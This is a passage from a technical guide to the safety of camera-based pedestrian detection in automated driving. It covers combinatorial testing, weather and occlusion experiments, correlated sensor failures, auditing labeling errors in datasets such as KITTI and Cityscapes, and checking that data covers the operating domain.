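|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a bicycle, legs hidden by a van, low sun | "Static object", with high confidence | Expects no movement and keeps to 40 km/h | The person steps out and the car hits them at close to full speed | Lower speed beside parked vehicles, whatever the detector reports |

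An analyst would add rows for the same person at other levels of uncertainty. If the detector's output is split between "static object" and "pedestrian", the harm depends on how cautiously the planner treats that output, as with the coarse classes. This case may therefore need a change to the planner, whereas a confident misclassification needs a measure that doesn't rely on the detector.

The two methods work well in sequence. CV-HAZOP supplies the conditions, and the failure analysis then shows which of them are worth testing on a track.

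### Testing conditions in combination

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) shows how testing can go wrong when it varies one condition at a time and leaves the others at their easiest setting. The paper describes the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative.

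In one example, a team wants to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle intruding into the lane. The team considers four candidate factors, each with a low and a high level.

| Factor | Low (−1) | High (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, sideways offset of the intruding vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| x₂, angle of the intruding vehicle | 0° | 30° |
| x₃, speed of the automated vehicle | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
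| x₄, rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

The team first tests the setting with all four factors low, then raises one factor at a time, repeating each setting 20 times for a total of 100 runs. It finds that offset and speed matter, and that angle and rain probably don't. It then tests all 16 combinations six times each, for a total of 96 runs. This time it finds that angle matters, and that its effect depends on speed. The estimates are also about a third more precise, with four fewer runs.

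Werling and colleagues had generated the data from a known formula, so the reason for the first result is easy to see:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

At low speed x₃ is −1, so the two terms that contain x₂ cancel and the angle has no effect. At high speed the terms add up, and turning the intruding vehicle from 0 to 30 degrees lowers the result by 8 units. The one-at-a-time tests varied the angle only at low speed, so they could not detect this effect.

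Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten factors with two levels each already give 1,024. Werling and colleagues rely on the experience that a few factors and their pairwise interactions usually explain most of the result, which allows much smaller test designs. Some combinations are impossible, such as rain in a tunnel. For common situations, recordings from ordinary driving may be enough, but conditions on the road tend to occur together. If most of a team's rainy recordings are also dark, the team cannot tell whether rain or darkness caused the missed detections.

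Track tests are expensive, so it makes sense to store the raw sensor data together with the true positions. The team can then run each new version of the software on the old recordings. This works for a new model but not for a new camera, because the recordings contain no images from it.

### Finding the limit

Testing each factor at two levels is enough to find out which conditions matter, but not how severe they can get before the detector is no longer good enough. To find that limit, the team increases the severity of the important conditions in steps. The team should use the measure from the requirement, which in the running example includes the longest run of missed frames in each encounter.

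As a made-up example, suppose such tests show that the detector meets its requirement when at least 40 pixels of a person's height are visible in clear light, and at least 60 when the camera faces a low sun. A car at 40 km/h travels about 28 m before it stops, including the half-second delay and the 22 m of gentle braking assumed earlier, so it has to detect the person from at least that far away.

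| Visible part of the person | Detection distance, clear light | Detection distance, low sun | Highest speed, clear light | Highest speed, low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole person | 71 m | 47 m | 40 km/h (ODD limit) | 40 km/h (ODD limit) |
| Upper half | 35 m | 24 m | 40 km/h (ODD limit) | 36 km/h |
| Top 45 cm | 19 m | 12 m | 32 km/h | 25 km/h |

The detector recognizes a half-hidden person in clear light and a fully visible person in front of the sun, but at 40 km/h it fails when the person is both half-hidden and in front of the sun. The table shows how much slower the car would have to go. The pixel count is only a rough guide, because 40 pixels of head and shoulders are probably easier to recognize than 40 pixels of trouser leg, so the team should record which part of the person was visible as well as how much.

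It should also note how often each condition occurs, since the crash bound in *The missing link* needs both numbers.

### Recent experiments with cameras and lidar

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested graded levels of sensor occlusion on BEVFusion, a detector that combines data from six cameras and a lidar in a single top-down map. They took a version trained on clean data from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore, and degraded its inputs without retraining it. They blurred parts of each camera image in the shape of real dirt patterns from another dataset and deleted a random share of the lidar points.

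The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is averaged over the object classes and runs from 0 to 100. Missed objects and false alarms both lower it.

| Lidar points deleted | 0% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar alone | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
| Lidar with clean cameras | 68.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 50.1 |

If a team required a score of 60, lidar alone would pass at 30 percent loss but fail at 60 percent. Adding cameras considerably raises the tolerable loss, since the combined system would pass at 70 percent and fail at 80 percent. Cameras alone scored 35.6 when clean and 20.9 when dirty. Dirty cameras with a clean lidar still scored 65.7, which is 2.8 points below the undamaged system.

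A system with both sensors therefore tolerates dirty cameras well but a failing lidar much less well. The camera-only detector in the running example has no lidar to fall back on, so the closest comparison is the drop from 35.6 to 20.9, a 41 percent loss.

An average score also doesn't show when an object is detected. In one sequence with 90 percent of the points deleted, lidar alone missed an object and detected it only five samples later, when it was closer. NuScenes has two annotated samples per second, so the delay was about 2.5 seconds. In that time a car at 40 km/h travels 28 m, the full distance available for reacting and stopping in the running example.

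Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, report a similar imbalance for misaligned sensors. They tested four detectors that combine lidar and camera, rotating either the lidar by 3 degrees or the camera by 3 degrees in the opposite direction. Both rotations produce the same misalignment between the sensors, but performance dropped substantially only when the lidar was rotated. They attribute this to the detectors getting position information mainly from the lidar. A camera-only detector would presumably be more sensitive to a misaligned camera.

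A misalignment of 3 degrees shifts the estimated position of an object 100 m away by 5.2 m, more than the width of a lane, and that of a pedestrian 10 m away by 0.52 m. Czarnecki's sample requirement allows an error of 0.5 m at 10 m, so the misalignment alone would exceed it.

Checking whether two sensors agree is not enough, because a correction can adjust the working sensor to match the faulty one. FlowCalib checks the lidar on its own. When the car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight towards it, but a lidar that has rotated out of alignment makes them appear to drift sideways. The experiments used the dataset's labels to remove moving objects, and a car on the road does not have these labels.

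Other work addresses how to correct sensor misalignment. *RC-AutoCalib* (2025) introduced random alignment errors between radar and camera, corrected them automatically, and measured a detection score only 0.27 percent below the score with the true calibration. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) describes a misalignment detector that can trigger recalibration after sensor drift or a temperature change. The detector missed some errors in the camera's internal geometry, and adjusting the camera's position and angle cannot fix all such errors.

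Software can also choose between sensors as conditions change. *SARFusion* (2026) keeps separate camera, lidar and combined paths and selects the more reliable ones for each object. The method scored 72.5 mAP on the nuScenes test set, and the paper reports consistent robustness gains in snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. Such a method helps only while at least one path is still reliable.

### Whether simulated bad weather predicts the real thing

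Most of these experiments added artificial damage to clean recordings. Kumar and colleagues chose simulation because nuScenes contains too few cases of severe fog, rain or dirt for a controlled test. Simulation also let them compare the same scenes with and without the damage, so nothing else could have caused the difference. Their dirt patterns came from lenses that had been on the road, so at least the shapes are realistic.

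The lidar simulation is less convincing. Kumar and colleagues write that fog and heavy rain reduce the number of returned points and the range. Their method deletes points evenly at all distances, so a nearby pedestrian loses the same share as a distant one. Real fog should remove few points from the nearby pedestrian and most or all from the distant one. Its droplets can also reflect the laser and create points where there is no object. The miss rate in the simulation could therefore be quite different from the miss rate on a foggy road, even if the total point loss is the same.

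The experiments also degraded only one type of sensor at a time. This models mud on the cameras fairly well, but fog affects cameras and lidar together. The score of 65.7 for dirty cameras with a clean lidar is therefore relevant to cleaning schedules but is weak evidence about driving in fog.

Severity scales are also a problem. Hu and colleagues' frost thresholds for one set of images did not hold for another, so there is little reason to equate "level 3 rain" in a simulator with a particular rainfall in mm/h.

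A team can check its own rain simulation at moderate cost by recording the same staged encounters in dry weather and in measured rain, adding simulated rain to the dry recordings, and comparing the misses at each distance in real and simulated rain. If the results agree, the team can use the simulation for rain levels between the measured ones. If they don't, the simulation can still help find conditions worth testing on the track, but the limits in the safety case should come from real weather. I would be more willing to treat a simulated failure as a warning than to accept a simulated pass as evidence.

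### Sensors that fail together

Adding a second or third sensor is the usual answer to bad conditions. Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar, in which the car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, the researchers add one to the number of misses and two to the number of trials, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (A later example in the paper prints the same values ten times too low.) If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the pedestrian is

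p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one encounter in 91,000. Testing the combined system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, so the assumption of independence saves a factor of 100 in testing.

If all the misses occur in heavy rain, and heavy rain accounts for 1 percent of encounters, the three sensors' average miss rates stay the same, but their rates in the rain are about 10, 20 and 30 percent. The formula then gives a failure probability of 9.8 percent in the rain, or about one in 1,000 over all encounters (own arithmetic). This overall probability is about 90 times the first estimate and no better than that of the best sensor alone. A test with 1,000 encounters would have a 38 percent chance of showing no joint failure.

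Werling and colleagues drop the assumption of independence in their full method and list several shared causes. Radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery, which lengthens the stopping distance. From 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 20 m, but at 4 m/s² on a slippery road it needs 35 m.

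Some shared causes lie in the development process. Two detectors trained on the same recordings may fail in the same situations, even if one uses a camera and the other a lidar. For this reason, the developers in one of the paper's examples train each sensor's network on its own dataset. They also check the training tools for errors that could affect all the networks.

A team should record every sensor's misses for each encounter and compare them within each condition. It should also keep in the analysis any condition that weakly affects several sensors, as Werling and colleagues recommend. Screening one sensor at a time would tend to discard such a condition.

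### Comparing the remedies

Doubling a camera's resolution doubles the number of pixels on a pedestrian, which helps at a distance but doesn't reveal any part of the body hidden behind a van. A narrower lens has the same effect without a change in resolution, but it captures less of the area to the sides, where people step into the road.

Camera placement is of limited help. Suppose the camera passes 1.5 m to the side of a parked van, and a person stands half a metre beyond the van's far corner and half a metre back from its side. The van blocks the line of sight to the person until the camera is 1.5 m short of the corner. Mounting the camera half a metre further from the van increases this distance to 2 m. In both cases the person is then 45 degrees to the side, outside the view of the 60-degree lens.

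Cleaning removes dirt but does not affect fog, glare or occlusion. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, perfect cleaning would have restored 14.7 points to the cameras alone, but only 2.8 to the cameras with a lidar. This suggests that cleaning matters far more for the detector in the running example than for a vehicle with both sensors.

Adding a sensor is the strongest remedy if the new sensor fails under different conditions from the camera. A lidar emits its own light, so it would help at dusk, but like the camera, it can't see through a van and has trouble with fog.

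Driving more slowly helps in nearly all of these conditions because it shortens the distance at which the car has to detect someone. In the running example, slowing to 30 km/h reduces that distance from 28 m to about 17 m. It also makes the trip longer, and passengers and following drivers will accept only a limited delay.

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is the most far-reaching measure. For example, BMW's restriction to motorway traffic jams avoids most encounters with pedestrians. But a rule such as "no operation in heavy rain" requires the car to recognize heavy rain, which is itself a perception task, and to have somewhere safe to go when the rain starts.

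In the running example, the first choices would be to keep the windscreen clean and to drive more slowly beside parked vehicles, since neither needs a new detector. A lidar would be worth its price if the operator wanted to drive at dusk.

### A gap entry for low sun and parked vehicles

The entry below uses the invented thresholds from above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F3 and F4: pedestrians partly hidden by parked vehicles, with the camera facing a low sun |
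| Claim affected | The detector reports every pedestrian early enough for the car to stop from 40 km/h |
| Mitigation | A lens hood, automatic washing of the windscreen in front of the camera, and a lower speed beside parked vehicles |
| Measurement | Track tests that combine occlusion, sun height, rain and vehicle speed, with the longest run of missed frames in each encounter. The detector needs 40 visible pixels in clear light and 60 in low sun |
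| Remainder | People who are completely hidden until they step out. The team has tested rain only up to 3 mm/h, and has compared simulated dirt with real dirt on one camera only |
| Restriction on use | At most 30 km/h beside parked vehicles, or 25 km/h when facing a low sun. No operation in rain above 3 mm/h |
| What would reopen it | A new camera, lens or mounting position, a camera found out of alignment in service, or a run of missed frames on the road in conditions that the tests had passed |

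## Measuring and correcting labeling errors

As the glare example showed, a pedestrian the camera barely records may also be missing from the labels. Labeling uncertainty (F5) affects both training and testing, but an error in the test labels directly changes the miss rate used in the safety case.

### Four kinds of error and three causes

A labeler can overlook an object, give it the wrong class or draw its box in the wrong place. In video, the labels can also be inconsistent over time. The boxes for one object in successive frames form its track, and a track may have gaps or jump from one person to another.

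Czarnecki and Salay give three reasons why labelers disagree: they don't know the concept well enough, the scene or sensor makes the right label uncertain, or they make a mistake. Each reason can lead to any of the four errors.

| Error | Unclear definition | Scene shows too little | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | The guidelines do not mention people on the pavement | Only a shoulder is visible behind the van | The labeler skips a person in plain view |
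| Wrong class | Someone pushing a bicycle becomes a "cyclist" | A distant figure could be walking or riding | The labeler presses the wrong key |
| Misplaced box | No rule says whether the box includes hidden legs | The labeler has to guess where the feet are | The labeler draws the box in a hurry |
| Inconsistent track | No rule says whether a person who reappears keeps the same number | Two people cross in the dark and swap numbers | Three frames in the middle have no box |
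| Remedy | Correct the definition and relabel the affected cases | Consult other frames or sensors, or record the case as undecided | Have a second person check, or run an automatic check |

A second labeler will catch most slips, but if the image shows too little to determine the label, the second labeler also has to guess.

Many labeling errors have causes that precede the labeling itself. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes in the automotive supply chain. One complained about guidelines 140 pages long. Another said that the guidelines did not define which pedestrians were "relevant", and that people on scooters were an unclear case. Labelers often did not know what the data were for. The study lists 18 recurring problems but does not measure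 how often each leads to a wrong label, so it is more useful as a checklist for reviewing a supplier than for estimating an error rate.

### Error rates in public driving datasets

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) audited 1,497 images with 896 pedestrian labels from KITTI, the dataset behind the stopped-car calculation. Labelers first drew a box around every human they could find. For each box, 11 people then answered whether it showed a real human, and another question covered what that human was doing. The answers gave each box a probability of showing a pedestrian.

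The researchers found 228 pedestrians without a label and 156 with a badly fitting box. This count covers boxes at least 25 pixels high with a probability of at least 0.5, outside the regions marked "don't care" in KITTI. With no size limit and those regions included, 683 pedestrians had no label. With a minimum height of 40 pixels and a minimum probability of 0.8, 42 pedestrians outside those regions had no label.

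The paper's false-negative rate of 18 to 49 percent includes pedestrians whose boxes fit badly. Pedestrians with no box make up 4 to 43 percent of all pedestrians, depending on the standard (own calculation). Their true share may be higher, because an unlabeled person who overlaps a labeled neighbour is counted as having a badly fitting box.

In a larger audit a year later, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabeled four datasets, two of which contain driving scenes. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. The loose standard counts objects of any size with a probability of at least 0.5, and the strict one counts those at least 40 pixels high with a probability of at least 0.8.

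| Dataset and standard | Missing | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, loose | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, strict | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, loose | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, strict | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

For Cityscapes, the researchers fully relabeled only the 500 validation images. In the other images they just added labels for missed objects, so the dataset's figures for box and class errors may be too low.

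Most of KITTI's missing objects are small, ambiguous or in regions that its creators chose not to label. But a team cannot adopt the strict standard unchanged, because distance from the car is a better filter than height in pixels. In the running example, a fully visible adult 71 m away is 40 pixels high, and a missing label at that distance hardly matters. A person 28 m away with only the top 45 cm showing is 27 pixels high. The strict standard would ignore this person, but the car may need to brake for them.

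Misplaced boxes can have a systematic cause. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 m from their correct position. A rotating lidar takes about 100 ms for one scan, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time. The labelers had apparently fitted each box to the laser points they saw, but the dataset gave all boxes in a scan the same time stamp. The error resembles one caused by an unclear definition, since nobody had specified which moment a box's position refers to.

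The researchers corrected the boxes by finding a physically possible path that also fitted the laser points. The corrected boxes contained 18 to 30 percent more of the points, after adjustment for motion. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves only 14 cm during a scan, so this error matters much more for cars.

Justo Miro's team added random errors of similar size to the test labels of Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. A detector's average precision fell by 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, which is more than its 2.3-point lead over an earlier method. The experiment probably overstates the typical effect because the error sizes came from the ten sequences with the fastest traffic. It also cannot show what happens when training and test labels share a systematic error, in which case a detector could learn to place boxes wrongly and still score well.

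Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* suggests that public datasets can help with data integrity because many people scrutinize them, but it still calls for an argument that the labels are sound. Popularity is weak evidence of correct labels, since KITTI had been public for 13 years when the first of these audits appeared.

### Computing agreement on a sample

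A team can start by having two or more people label the same random sample of images independently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of objects on which they agree, but if nearly every object is a pedestrian, two people who always answer "pedestrian" will agree nearly every time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements, and Dₑ is the share expected if the same labels were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

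For object detection, the first step is to decide which labelers' boxes refer to the same object. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) matches the boxes by their overlap before comparing classes. If only one labeler marked an object, the other's answer counts as "no object". The table shows invented results for 100 objects.

| | B: pedestrian | B: cyclist | B: no object |
|---|---|---|---|
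| A: pedestrian | 70 | 4 | 6 |
| A: cyclist | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| A: no object | 8 | 0 | – |

A and B agree on 80 objects, so Dₒ is 0.20. Together they gave 200 answers: 160 "pedestrian", 26 "cyclist" and 14 "no object". The chance that two answers drawn at random from these 200 differ is

Dₑ = 1 − (160 · 159 + 26 · 25 + 14 · 13) / (200 · 199) = 0.340

and therefore

α = 1 − 0.20 / 0.340 = 0.41

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst call agreement values from 0.4 up to 0.6 "moderate" and values of 0.6 and above "substantial". *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) gives 0.67 as a common benchmark for good agreement. These thresholds are conventions and do not come from a safety requirement.

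Only six of the 20 disagreements in the table concern the class. If a better definition led labelers to agree on "pedestrian" in all six cases, α would rise to just 0.53, because the other 14 disagreements concern whether there is anyone to label at all. The result also depends on how much two boxes must overlap to count as a match. If the threshold is too strict, two slightly different boxes around one person are counted as two objects, each apparently missed by one labeler.

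With three or more labelers, the team can recompute α leaving out one labeler at a time, as the 2019 paper does. If agreement improves markedly without one person, that person may need training. If it stays low whoever is left out, the problem is more likely to be the definition or the images.

Conflicting labels also limit a detector's measurable performance, because no detector can match two labels that contradict each other. *Label Convergence* (2024) uses repeated labels to estimate this upper limit.

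Agreement between labelers doesn't reveal the people both overlooked. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen animals from two independent counts, and the same method can be applied here. Labeler A marked 92 objects, B marked 94, and both marked 86, which suggests a total of 92 · 94 / 86 ≈ 100.6. Between them they marked 100 distinct objects, so by this estimate both missed fewer than one. But the method assumes that the labelers miss objects independently, and a person in a dark coat behind a van is hard for both to see. The true number of objects missed by both could be much higher, so the team still needs an audit.

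### Settling disputes and auditing the result

Once the team has corrected the definition, it can collect more answers for the disputed boxes. Labelers need a "can't tell" option, or they will guess. In the pedestrian audit, asking 11 people "Is it a pedestrian?" took about 38 seconds per box. Asking two simpler questions, whether the object was a human and what the human was doing, took 57 seconds in total. Another round of answers for disputed boxes raised the average to 78 seconds.

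The cheapest version introduced several hundred errors when judged against the most careful labels, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that poor relabeling adds more errors than it removes. The careful labels appear to include many of the answers from the more expensive versions, which gives those versions an advantage. Even so, results based on a few answers per box depend heavily on chance. If seven of 11 people say "pedestrian", the 95 percent interval for the underlying share runs from about 0.35 to 0.85 (own arithmetic).

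The team should not force every dispute over a box into a yes or no. It can store the share of yes answers with the box as a soft label, and mark the box as undecided if more answers do not settle the dispute.

The next step is for people who did not label the images to audit a random sample of them. They have to search each whole image, since checking existing boxes cannot reveal a missing one. Any relabeled dataset needs this audit too, because relabeling can still miss objects. In the 2026 study, experts searched 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels lacked 41.5 percent of visible objects. The new labels, which had gone through three rounds of searching, still lacked 11.6 percent. On the Cityscapes validation images, the share of missing objects fell from 11.1 percent in the original labels to 3.8 percent in the new ones.

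### Searching for errors with a model

A random audit estimates the error rate but finds only the errors in its sample. To find more, engineers can run a detector on the labeled images and have people check any detections that match no label.

Penquitt and colleagues compared several ways to choose which detections to check. ObjectLab scores mismatches between detections and labels. MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether a detection is correct, and loss inspection flags individual objects with large training errors. For each method, the table shows what share of the proposed label errors were real and what share of all label errors the method found.

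| Method | Cityscapes: proposals correct | Cityscapes: errors found | KITTI: proposals correct | KITTI: errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every unmatched detection | 1.5% | 99.6% | 1.8% | almost 100% |
| Most confident detections first | 28.1% | 43.8% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| ObjectLab | 24.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| MetaDetect | 24.1% | 33.5% | 51.2% | 15.9% |
| Loss inspection | 18.9% | 41.5% | 21.3% | 24.8% |

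Sorting by the detector's confidence gave the best balance on both datasets and is the easiest method to set up. On Cityscapes, a person would check between three and four proposals for each real error and still miss more than half of the errors. The results would probably be worse in practice, because the researchers chose each cut-off knowing the right answers. Loss inspection used a different detector, so its figures are not directly comparable.

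*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a model on simulated label errors, which are easy to produce. This approach calls for caution because Penquitt found that existing methods that had done well on artificial errors struggled with real ones.

The choice of detector also limits how many labeling errors can be found, because a ranking method cannot recover a person whom the detector never proposed. In the 2025 audit, YOLOX detected 186 of 330 missing or badly labeled pedestrians, while Cascade R-CNN detected 260.

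For video, a tool can look for unlabeled objects that appear consistently over many frames. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) tested such a tool, Fixy, on a driving dataset from Lyft. Of its highest-ranked proposals, 69 percent were real errors, compared with 32 percent for simpler hand-written checks. A manual search found errors in 32 of 46 scenes, but there were too many errors for the researchers to measure what share of the missing boxes Fixy had found.

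### Labels generated by other models

Since labeling by hand is slow, some teams let a model generate the labels or propose them for approval. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) shows a daytime driving scene in which one model's labels were more accurate than the human ones, but also examples from other datasets in which models chose the wrong class. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) used a model to estimate vehicle dimensions, and some of its apparent errors turned out to be errors in the human labels. Others probably arose because the model gave factory dimensions, while the labels in Waymo's dataset may include mirrors and antennas.

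The main danger is that the labeling model and the detector under test make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in the test images. The labeling model misses 80 of them and the detector misses 60, including 50 that the labeling model also missed. The test then has 920 labels, of which the detector misses 10, so its measured miss rate is 1.1 percent instead of the true 6.0 percent. If the errors were independent, the measured rate would be close to 6 percent. Such an overlap is likely if the two models were trained on similar data.

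Human approval helps only if reviewers actually check the labels. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators trusted their tools too much and approved labels without checking them. The 2026 audit measured a related effect by asking people to classify objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the share who chose that class by 6.1 percentage points on Cityscapes and by 16.8 points for kitchen objects in another dataset, but not on KITTI. Some reviewers should therefore work without seeing the suggested class.

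It also helps to base labels on information the detector lacks. Labelers can watch the next few seconds of a recording, see a person step out from behind the van, and trace that person back to the first frame in which a shoulder was visible. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) adds a view from above to label lidar recordings made on the ground. Because manual labels are imperfect too, the researchers also checked their method against a vehicle whose position and dimensions they knew accurately. A team testing a pedestrian detector could do something similar on a track, with a dummy at a surveyed position.

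### How missing labels change a test result

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A detector misses 500 of 10,000 labeled pedestrians, which is 5.0 percent. Auditors search all the test images and find 200 pedestrians without a label, of whom the detector missed 120. The corrected miss rate is

(500 + 120) / (10,000 + 200) = 620 / 10,200 = 6.1 percent

The labels left out only 2 percent of the pedestrians, but counting those people raises the number of misses by 24 percent. The miss rate would have stayed the same if the detector had missed 5 percent of them, as it did with the labeled pedestrians. It missed 60 percent because labelers tend to overlook people who are distant, poorly lit or half hidden, and detectors have trouble with them too. If similar people are also missing from the training labels, the detector has learned to treat them as background.

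The original test had counted the other 80 as false alarms, the same problem as with the wheelchair users.

Corrections can also lower the miss rate. If 40 of the original labels turned out to mark posters, and the detector had rightly ignored 30 of them, the rate would be 590 of 10,160, or 5.8 percent.

The auditors should also record whether the 120 new misses involve 120 different people or ten people each missed in 12 successive frames, because the latter would match the hazardous pattern for a pedestrian who steps out.

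Relabeling can also change how detectors rank. Penquitt and colleagues report that rankings stayed largely stable, but KITTI is an exception. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 mAP on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first among six models. The detectors trained on the original labels had probably learned not to detect the kinds of objects that KITTI's labelers left out.

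### A gap entry for the labels

Suppose that after the audit, a second group searches a random tenth of the images and finds six more unlabeled pedestrians. This suggests about 60 in the whole test set, with a 95 percent interval of 22 to 131 if the omissions are independent. The labelers also could not agree on 90 boxes, which have not been counted so far, and the detector reported nothing in 45 of them. If the test set contains 131 more pedestrians, the detector missed them all, and all 90 disputed boxes show pedestrians, the miss rate is 796 of 10,421, or 7.6 percent. Subjective logic, discussed again under recording the remaining gaps, offers a less pessimistic way to include such doubts.

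| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F5, with causes in F1 and F3: people half hidden by vehicles, people in dark clothing, and people getting out of cars |
| Claim affected | The detector's miss rate per frame is within the requirement |
| Mitigation: errors corrected | Auditors added 200 missing pedestrians to the test labels, and the measured miss rate rose from 5.0 to 6.1 percent |
| Measurement | Krippendorff's α on a sample with two independent labelers, a search of all test images, and a second search of a random tenth |
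| Remainder: errors estimated to remain | About 60 unlabeled pedestrians (22 to 131) |
| Remainder: no agreed answer | 90 boxes that stayed in dispute after 22 answers each. The detector reported nothing in 45 of them |
| Restriction on use | Engineers use 7.6 percent when they compare the detector with the requirement. The lower speed beside parked vehicles stays in force |
| What would reopen it | A new version of the pedestrian definition, a new labeling supplier or labeling model, or a person missed on the road who also has no label in similar recordings |

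## Checking data coverage against the operating domain

Correct labels help only with people who appear in the recordings. Development coverage (F2) and operational domain uncertainty (F7) both require comparing a dataset with the road, so one list of attributes can serve for both. The team makes this comparison before release for F2 and repeats it for F7 for as long as the vehicle drives.

### Turning the ODD into attributes

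To measure how much "daytime city driving at up to 40 km/h" a dataset contains, the team first has to split the ODD into attributes with a few values each. Czarnecki and Salay propose labeling the training and test data with such attributes so that a program can compute how often each value occurs. For the running example, the list could look like this.

| Attribute | Values | How the car can check it while driving |
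|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear daylight, overcast, low sun ahead, tunnel | Clock, position, map and camera exposure |
| Weather | Dry, wet road, light rain, rain close to the 3 mm/h limit | Rain sensor |
| Place | Crosswalk, bus stop, gap between parked vehicles, open road | Map, and the parked vehicles it has detected |
| Visible part of the person | Whole, upper half, top 45 cm, one side only | Only after it has detected the person |
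| Kind of pedestrian | Adult on foot, child, person pushing a bicycle, wheelchair user, person getting out of a car | Only after it has detected the person |

What the team can do about a gap depends on the last column. The team can exclude tunnels from the ODD because the map shows where they are. Wheelchair users will use the street anyway, and the car would have to recognize them before it could react, so the team cannot exclude them. It therefore needs more recordings to fill gaps in the last two rows.

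Four attributes with four values and one with five give 4 · 4 · 4 · 4 · 5 = 1,280 combinations. The team then counts the encounters in each combination. Meeting one person once counts as one encounter, however many frames it spans, because someone who stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 nearly identical frames.

Many of the combinations will be empty even in a large dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 encounters, an average of almost eight per combination, but only 20 involve wheelchair users. Those 20 encounters can fill at most 20 of the 256 combinations with a wheelchair user, so at least 236 are empty.

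Some combinations have no data because they cannot occur. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives a method for counting combinations of features in test drives. With n independent features there are 2ⁿ classes of scenario, so the three features in the paper's introductory example give eight, and the drives contained only one of them. But features often depend on each other. For example, a car can't overtake where there is only one lane. The method therefore arranges the features in a tree and counts only the possible classes. In its running example, ruling out rain in tunnels removes 160 of the 1,280 combinations.

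For the rest, the team can search its unlabeled recordings, stage the situation on a track, or narrow the ODD. Altering copies of existing images takes less work. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calls examples "known unknowns" if they are so similar to known ones that a program can derive their labels. For example, mirroring an image of a pedestrian whose left side is hidden produces an image of one whose right side is hidden. Such copies are useful for training, but they add little to a test because they are not new encounters. Mirroring also can't produce images of wheelchair users from images of adults on foot.

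### Covering pairs of values

Since 1,280 combinations are too many for most teams to fill, testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of one attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other. Six pairs of attributes have 4 · 4 = 16 value pairs each, and four have 4 · 5 = 20, so the total is

6 · 16 + 4 · 20 = 176

Each encounter covers ten of these pairs. Twenty well-chosen encounters can cover all 176, although avoiding impossible pairs may require a few more (own calculation).

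One encounter per pair shows very little about the miss rate. By the 3/n rule, the team needs about 300 encounters without a dangerous run of misses to show that such a run occurs in fewer than 1 percent of encounters. Repeating each of the 20 situations 300 times takes 6,000 encounters and covers every pair at least 300 times. Repeating every full combination 300 times would take 384,000 encounters.

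The smaller set leaves out most combinations of three or more values. The five attributes have 736 value triples, and 20 situations can contain at most 200 of them. A wheelchair user whose lower half is hidden, with a low sun behind them, has at best about a one in four chance of being included, even though the data cover every pair of these conditions. If the detector fails only when all three coincide, a pairwise test may well miss the failure.

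Pairwise coverage also doesn't account for attributes missing from the list. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. The table above has a value for "child" but none for clothing or coloured reflections, so a team could report 100 percent coverage without any recordings of such a scene.

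### Estimating how much is missing

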